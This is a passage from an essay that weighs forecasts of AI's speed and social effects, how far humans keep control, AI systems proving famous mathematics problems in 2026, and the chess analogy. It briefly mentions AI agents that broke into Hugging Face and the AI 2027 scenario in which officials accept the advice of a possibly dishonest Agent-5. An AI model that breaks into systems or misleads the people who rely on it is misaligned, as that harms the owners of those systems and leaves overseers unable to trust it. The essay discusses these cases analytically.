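In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, since benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Narayanan weakened this claim in July 2026, when he told a machine-learning conference in Seoul that the framework is right "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one from self-improving AI (*What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan 2026). He still held that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and he expects future jobs to be radically different from today's.

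Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* shows how they have applied the framework in 2026. In May they questioned whether AI's risks call for extraordinary government intervention. In June they wrote that AI had not replaced software engineers and would not. In August they reported the experiment in which agents failed to produce acceptable research papers. That result supports their view of how capable AI was at the time, but it cannot show what AI will never do.

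Other critics accept the slow timetable but dispute the word "normal". When machines took over muscle work, people moved to brain work, and *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* asks where they would go if machines took over that too. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the podcast host Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that a change on the scale of electricity still sounds rather abnormal. Narayanan replied that such a change should be taken seriously but would need decades. He may be right about the speed, but a slow change can still end people's control, as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

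### Many minds instead of one

Both forecasts describe AI as something that people either direct or lose to. James Evans, the sociologist who studied citations with Chu, and his coauthors Bratton and Agüera y Arcas expect billions of people and perhaps trillions of AI agents to work together in shifting groups, with intelligence "growing like a city". Their essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), which *Science* published in March, rejects the image of a single mind that raises itself to godlike intelligence.

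Evans and Agüera y Arcas support one part of this with experiments. With other colleagues, they studied models that write out their reasoning before answering, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. On hard problems, the models produced something like a conversation between different points of view, with questions and corrections. Accuracy improved when the researchers strengthened this pattern, which suggests that it helps cause good reasoning. Models also developed more of it when engineers rewarded them only for right answers.

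The rest of the argument is analogy. Evans and colleagues say that earlier leaps in intelligence came from larger social units, as when primates lived in bigger groups, people acquired language, and states invented writing and bureaucracy. Even the primate example is disputed, because in 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Even if one model reasons by simulating a debate, it does not follow that future AI will be spread among many owners or that people will take part.

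A large group of agents can also be a threat. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were a kind of society with no human members. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is many copies that think together. Evans and colleagues say that people will stay in the loop, but their reasons are mostly about what institutions ought to do. For example, they propose that a labour ministry's AI should check companies' hiring software for unfairness, so that no single intelligence regulates itself.

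Their own example of a Sumerian scribe makes the result less reassuring. The scribe kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, so the system, they write, was functionally more intelligent than he was. People in a city of trillions of agents might likewise take part in everything and understand little of it. That is close to the fourth kind of end, a world that people can no longer understand, and it doesn't require a machine that rules over them.

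### What uptake and output can settle

Vast numbers of people have quickly taken up chatbots, but that alone does not refute the slow forecast, because Narayanan and Kapoor always distinguished trying a product from changing how one works. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel told a conference in November that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). Amodei, by contrast, had written in January that companies were adopting it much faster than any previous technology.

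Hours of use are a better test than the number of users. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, whose survey supplied the figure of 40 per cent, found that the share of American working hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1 per cent in November 2024 to 5.7 per cent in August 2025. At that rate, the share would double about every 19 months and pass half in mid-2030. Two measurements are too few for a reliable forecast, and the share will level off at some point. But if it passed a quarter before 2030, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to explain why reorganising firms should still take decades.

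They also say it is unclear whether technologies now spread faster than they used to. But the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them 45 years after invention on average, with newer ones arriving sooner. AI could spread faster still. Electrification had to wait for new factories, whereas a new software company can build its work around AI from the start and compete with older firms within months. Amodei expects such start-ups to drive much of AI's spread, which is why he writes that slow diffusion will "merely buy us time".

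Weak effects on output do not yet refute the fast forecast either. American productivity is still growing at an ordinary rate, but Amodei's five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists. By his definition, it probably doesn't exist yet. Models now prove famous theorems, but in November the best ones still fell short on Epoch AI's everyday work tasks. The productivity figures are stronger evidence against the claim that the transformation is already well under way. Altman's evidence in 2025 included reports from scientists that AI had made them two or three times as productive, but METR's study of programmers showed how wrong such impressions can be.

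Amodei counts his forecast from the arrival of powerful AI. People may disagree about whether it has arrived, so he could always answer disappointing results by saying that it had not. His account of medicine allows a fairer test. If promising drugs take about a year to test, then a few years after the companies agree that they have such a system, doctors should have several new treatments that work far better than the old ones. If they have only better research papers by then, the bottlenecks will have been as strong as his critics said.

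The evidence on jobs is mixed. AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, yet the company still employs engineers, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case for gradual change depends on workers moving to whatever machines cannot yet do. Amodei replies that AI companies look for those gaps and train the next model to fill them, often within months. Both can be right for a time, because a programmer can keep moving to new tasks as long as new tasks appear faster than models learn them.

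### When control is only a formality

People might keep all their legal powers and still be unable to use them. To control an event, they have to notice it, understand it and agree on a response before it is too late. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's sped-up version of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy keeps all his authority but has only 20 minutes to use it, and may have to accept what his advisers recommend.

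Advice from AI would help with understanding and speed. But a president with no time to check the advice would have to trust it, much like the officials in *AI 2027* who almost always accept Agent-5's advice. This is safe only if the AI is honest, so it depends on solving the alignment problem, which Altman puts first on his list. Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid relying on honesty, but their objection to having people approve every action applies here too, because people who check in a hurry soon approve whatever they are shown.

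People can set rules in advance to control some events that move too fast for them to react to. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes in the Flash Crash. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. No person could have picked that moment to stop trading, but people had written the rule that triggered the pause. Regulators later added further limits of this kind, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a model for AI.

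A pause works on a stock exchange because it binds every trader at once and does little harm. Stopping a hospital's diagnostic AI or a country's power grid would do much more harm, and would become harder as people forgot how to do the work themselves. A pause in AI development would also have to bind companies in rival countries. Anthropic warns that AI able to design its own successor could arrive before most institutions are ready for it. In his January essay, as Quartz summarises it, Amodei argued that nobody in the AI race can be trusted to slow it down, because the prize is too attractive. By autumn he was asking the whole industry to slow down, but neither he nor any single government could make every company do so.

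## Mathematics in 2026

Pure mathematics is free of most of the limits that Amodei thinks would slow even very intelligent machines. A proof needs no patients, factories or permits, and a computer can check it. In 2026 AI began solving dozens of famous open problems, so mathematicians have already experienced the kind of acceleration that people in other fields are still forecasting.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

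*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), the broadest measurement, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. No earlier year had more than four. The rate rose about seventyfold, from less than one a year to the equivalent of 64 a year.

Some mathematicians suspected that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, single exceptions that refute a general claim. In July, Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem almost 90 years old. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who was unimpressed because there are a great many polynomials and machines can easily check them. But among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples make up a fifth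 of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results from the past decade.

Ranking problems by mentions measures their fame, so a problem that many papers use as an assumption ranks high even if we learn little from its solution, while a deep question without a settled name ranks low. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that its own list of open problems relies on mathematicians' opinions to separate major results from minor ones. At the recent pace, the remaining 68 problems on the list of 100 would run out in about 13 months, though they are presumably harder. The count shows that there was a burst, but not whether the pace is still rising.

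OpenAI released the largest single batch on 6 October. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had tried about 4,000 open problems and solved roughly one in eleven. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), most attempts used a single prompt, and each solution took about three hours of computing on average. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner at UCLA, had predicted in December 2025 that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures within a few years (Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*), and OpenAI's attempt on that scale came ten months later.

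Li and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that it revised 14 more in that time. None of the three came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Only 127 of the 372 solutions had one, and many of the papers run to more than 100 pages (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). Three errors in 722 papers is a low rate, but one day of reading would not have found subtle errors.

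The most famous problem solved was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some obvious ones, lie on one vertical line. The further the zeros are from that line, the more irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a region that narrows with height. One of OpenAI's manuscripts ruled them out in a strip of constant width, and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human would instantly have won a Fields Medal for that result. Six weeks later Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis. Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

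Theoretical computer science sped up too. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote in November about a new AI-assisted theorem on quantum computers. In 2025 it would have been one of the year's most important results in his field, but he now had to remind himself that it had happened (Durden's *Führender Informatiker warnt, dass KI-Labore «Bomben» zurückhalten*). Rosa would call this a contraction of the present, in which news goes stale sooner.

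### Who had the ideas

Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof with Claude for about six weeks. He had seen two ideas combine into a surprisingly simple proof in an easier setting, and he steered the work towards a matching situation for the real problem. Claude then supplied decisive steps, including the length of a long chain of transformations that the argument depends on. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he was not yet expert in the parts it had worked out.

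The proof fills about 17 million lines of Lean, spread over 175,187 files. The day after the announcement, the groups that maintain Lean and its library of theorems, Mathlib, declared their "full confidence" in it (Singal, *The Strange, Dark Tale*, 2026). They confirmed that the files compile, that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). Others have since cut the code to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000 (Defector, *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*). The shorter code is easier to study, but it still does not explain why the hypothesis is true.

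Another case from November documents the division of labour in more detail. In 2008 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that quantum computers cannot be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on random data, which lack the hidden patterns that quantum computers exploit. In August 2026 four researchers at Stanford proved this for a special case. On 6 November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a general proof. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) describes who did what:

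- An Anthropic model, then unreleased, found the whole proof by the third day of its run. AI also wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean code.
- David Turturean, who works at the startup, built the system that ran the model, reviewed the paper and answers for its correctness.
- Lean checked the four final theorems. A human reader still has to confirm that the statement in the code means the same as the published conjecture.

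Aaronson wrote that he thinks the proof is correct but does not fully understand it. The startup had shown the proof to leading researchers, who explained it (UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*). So the AI came up with the ideas, while people chose the problem, took responsibility and explained the proof.

In other work, people contribute more of the mathematics. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a November paper on networks, discloses that Claude found the first algorithm and that the authors then simplified it and replaced one of its components. For *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams--Tutte Theorem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra suggested that a stronger theorem was true and proposed an approach, and the authors then built a substantially different proof.

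The effect of AI on one person's output can be much smaller than headlines suggest. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates a gain of about 50 per cent, although AI often does in minutes what used to take hours. A machine that did a third of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged would produce the same gain. The remaining work includes choosing theorems, arranging the material clearly and understanding it. Slow tasks of this kind also hold back growth in the economic models.

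### The declarations

OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The company says it put its model to work on such problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). Soon afterwards 25 winners of the Fields Medal, or 28 by *The Economist*'s count, published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a stand-in for the real aim, understanding. They warned that companies that use famous problems to test their models may close off lines of research without producing new techniques or questions. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed it.

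The October release came less than a month after the declaration. An advisory group of nine mathematicians had asked the companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice about how to release the results, but it did not stop the tests. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, complained in *Slopocalypse* that the company had not even organised the papers usefully. The Association for Human Mathematics, in a statement that Tao shared, called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" (TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*). Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, said on French radio that he had wept and that they had annihilated his field of research (Revue21's *Maths et IA*).

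Mathematicians lost influence over the direction of their subject to other people, the OpenAI staff who chose the problems and the release date. A machine that followed instructions was enough to cause this shift, as in the second ending of *AI 2027*.

The quarrel over credit is harder to settle because the old rules were written on the assumption that whoever found a proof also understood it. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis but requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance, rules that its president, Martin Bridson, says date from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof of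 his own after nearly twelve years of work without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, criticised Alpöge for publishing a proof he did not fully understand (*Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026)).

OpenAI changed its approach for its next release, in late October. It asked outside experts to explain the results in computer science and physics, let them take credit for what they wrote, and sought no credit for its models (Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). One manuscript disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that certain problems have no fast solution. Hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis, and the scientists who proposed it are now among those studying the proof.

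Many mathematicians welcome the change. A reporter who spoke to more than 20 of them at their world congress in July found that many were optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future (Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was not optimistic and was confident that AI would surpass professional mathematicians very soon. He was also worried about AI safety, and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London, who enjoys being a "conductor, rather than doubling up as the whole orchestra". It also reports that in 2000 Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, predicted a golden age in which computers would do the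 boring parts, but did not expect it to last.

### Whether machines can leave understanding to people

Until recently, a mathematician could be sure of a proof only by following its reasoning. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) points out that Lean can check a proof without anyone having to understand it. Kontorovich trusts the computer's check of the Riemann proof because it is far stricter than his own. But he told the Associated Press that he does not understand the proof yet and will have to do that work himself (HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*).

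A model can write a good explanation, perhaps better than any professor's, but each reader still has to understand it for themselves. If the purpose of mathematics is for people to understand it, a machine that proves everything has not finished the job, though its proofs are enough for an engineer who only needs to know that a formula holds.

A specialist who needed a month to read each of the 722 manuscripts would take 60 years to finish. Hundreds of specialists could divide them up, but OpenAI's model produced them within weeks and could produce more before the specialists were done. A body of correct mathematics that no living person has read would be a small example of the fourth kind of end, a world people can no longer understand, though a mild one because anyone could still start reading the papers.

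People may also lose the practice through which they learn to understand mathematics. Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of *Quanta Magazine*, says that mathematicians pose problems because they make interesting journeys, and that AI skips to the end. Some researchers have stopped listing open conjectures at the end of their papers so that bots can't collect them (*Mathspocalypse now*, The Week, 2026). According to Defector's article, good conjectures are a limited resource, and mathematicians find new ones while struggling with old ones. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics and progress stalls anyway. He presents it as a future to avoid, and is optimistic himself.

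There is some evidence against this worry. In May an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points in the plane, and a week later human researchers had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture. In that case the model's result led to more human work. But this was an early case, and the next model might have found the second result before the researchers did.

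It is unclear who would pay for human understanding of mathematics. Universities employ mathematicians partly to teach, and governments fund their research partly for its uses. If machines supply the useful results, mathematicians will have to defend human understanding either as worth having for its own sake, as musicians defend live performance, or as a way to monitor the machines.

### Chess after 1997

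Chess players have had decades to get used to stronger machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the champion, lost to a program on a computer anyone could buy. No champion since has had a realistic chance in an even match.

People kept playing chess after machines surpassed them. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. These accounts are free and many are idle, so far fewer people play regularly. The pandemic and a popular television series also brought in many newcomers. Still, there is little sign that the machines' superiority drove people away.

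Evidence on livelihoods is patchier. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, while the 2024 championship match was worth $2.5 million, or about a third as much after inflation. The Cold War had made the earlier match unusually valuable, so machines are not the obvious cause of the fall. Other income has grown. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, broadcasts online to a large audience, and in 2022 Chess.com paid about $83 million for the company that Magnus Carlsen had co-founded. A few stars do well, as before, and most professionals depend on teaching, leagues and small prizes.

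Chess players now memorise long openings that engines have worked out, and organisers search players for hidden phones. Carlsen, who gave up his world title for lack of motivation, has promoted a version of the game that shuffles the starting position to make this preparation useless. Players have also learned from machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by Go professionals and found that their decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared. Lee Sedol, a Go champion who lost to one of those programs in 2016, retired three years later, saying that AI could not be beaten.

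Teams of a person and a chess engine beat engines alone for a while, which supported the hope behind Vinge's proposal for such teams. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters with computers of their own. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of the player or the machine. The advantage has since almost vanished. In correspondence chess, whose rules allow engines, the great majority of games in recent world championship finals have been draws. The few wins suggest that a careful person can still occasionally add a little.

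Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in 106 experiments on other tasks. Teams of people and AI tended to gain when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If mathematics follows chess, Saha's time as a conductor will be short. Alpöge's account of being outpaced near the finish fits this prediction, although he still had to find the right starting point.

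The comparison with games fails in one respect. djbinder observes that Go is a contest between people, so professionals can keep competing however strong machines become, whereas a theorem stays proved. Once the Riemann hypothesis is proved, for example, nobody else can be the first to prove it.

### Why one field may mislead

AI advanced so quickly in mathematics partly because a computer can reject a wrong proof at no risk. A model can make thousands of bad attempts, and only the one that passes counts. Yudkowsky fears that the same method will work for anything that can be tested, including AI research, though agents have so far done badly at judging what is worth testing. Physics is harder to automate. Matt Pines, who runs Physical Superintelligence, notes that experiments have to confirm its results, and Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without obtaining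 a realistic quantum theory of gravity. For questions such as how to raise a child or when to end a war, nobody can write a program to check the answers.

Chess players could keep their game because it exists for them. A federation can ban engines from a tournament, and spectators still want to watch two people play. A hospital cannot refuse a better diagnosis so that its doctors can enjoy their work, and a company that bans AI may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Mathematicians are somewhere in between. They may do mathematics by hand as long as they like, but they could not persuade AI companies to stop working on the famous problems.

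Neither field has much effect on how other people live. When the Riemann hypothesis was settled, no government lost power and few people outside universities had to change their plans. Aaronson wrote that the week looked much like the beginning of an AI singularity as he had always imagined it, and he hoped it would be one only for his own small corner of the world. But he said he was virtually certain, from several reliable sources, that AI companies were holding back at least one major result in cryptography, though he had not seen the details. If he is right, mathematics could soon affect everyone who uses a bank, because online encryption depends on problems that nobody can solve quickly.
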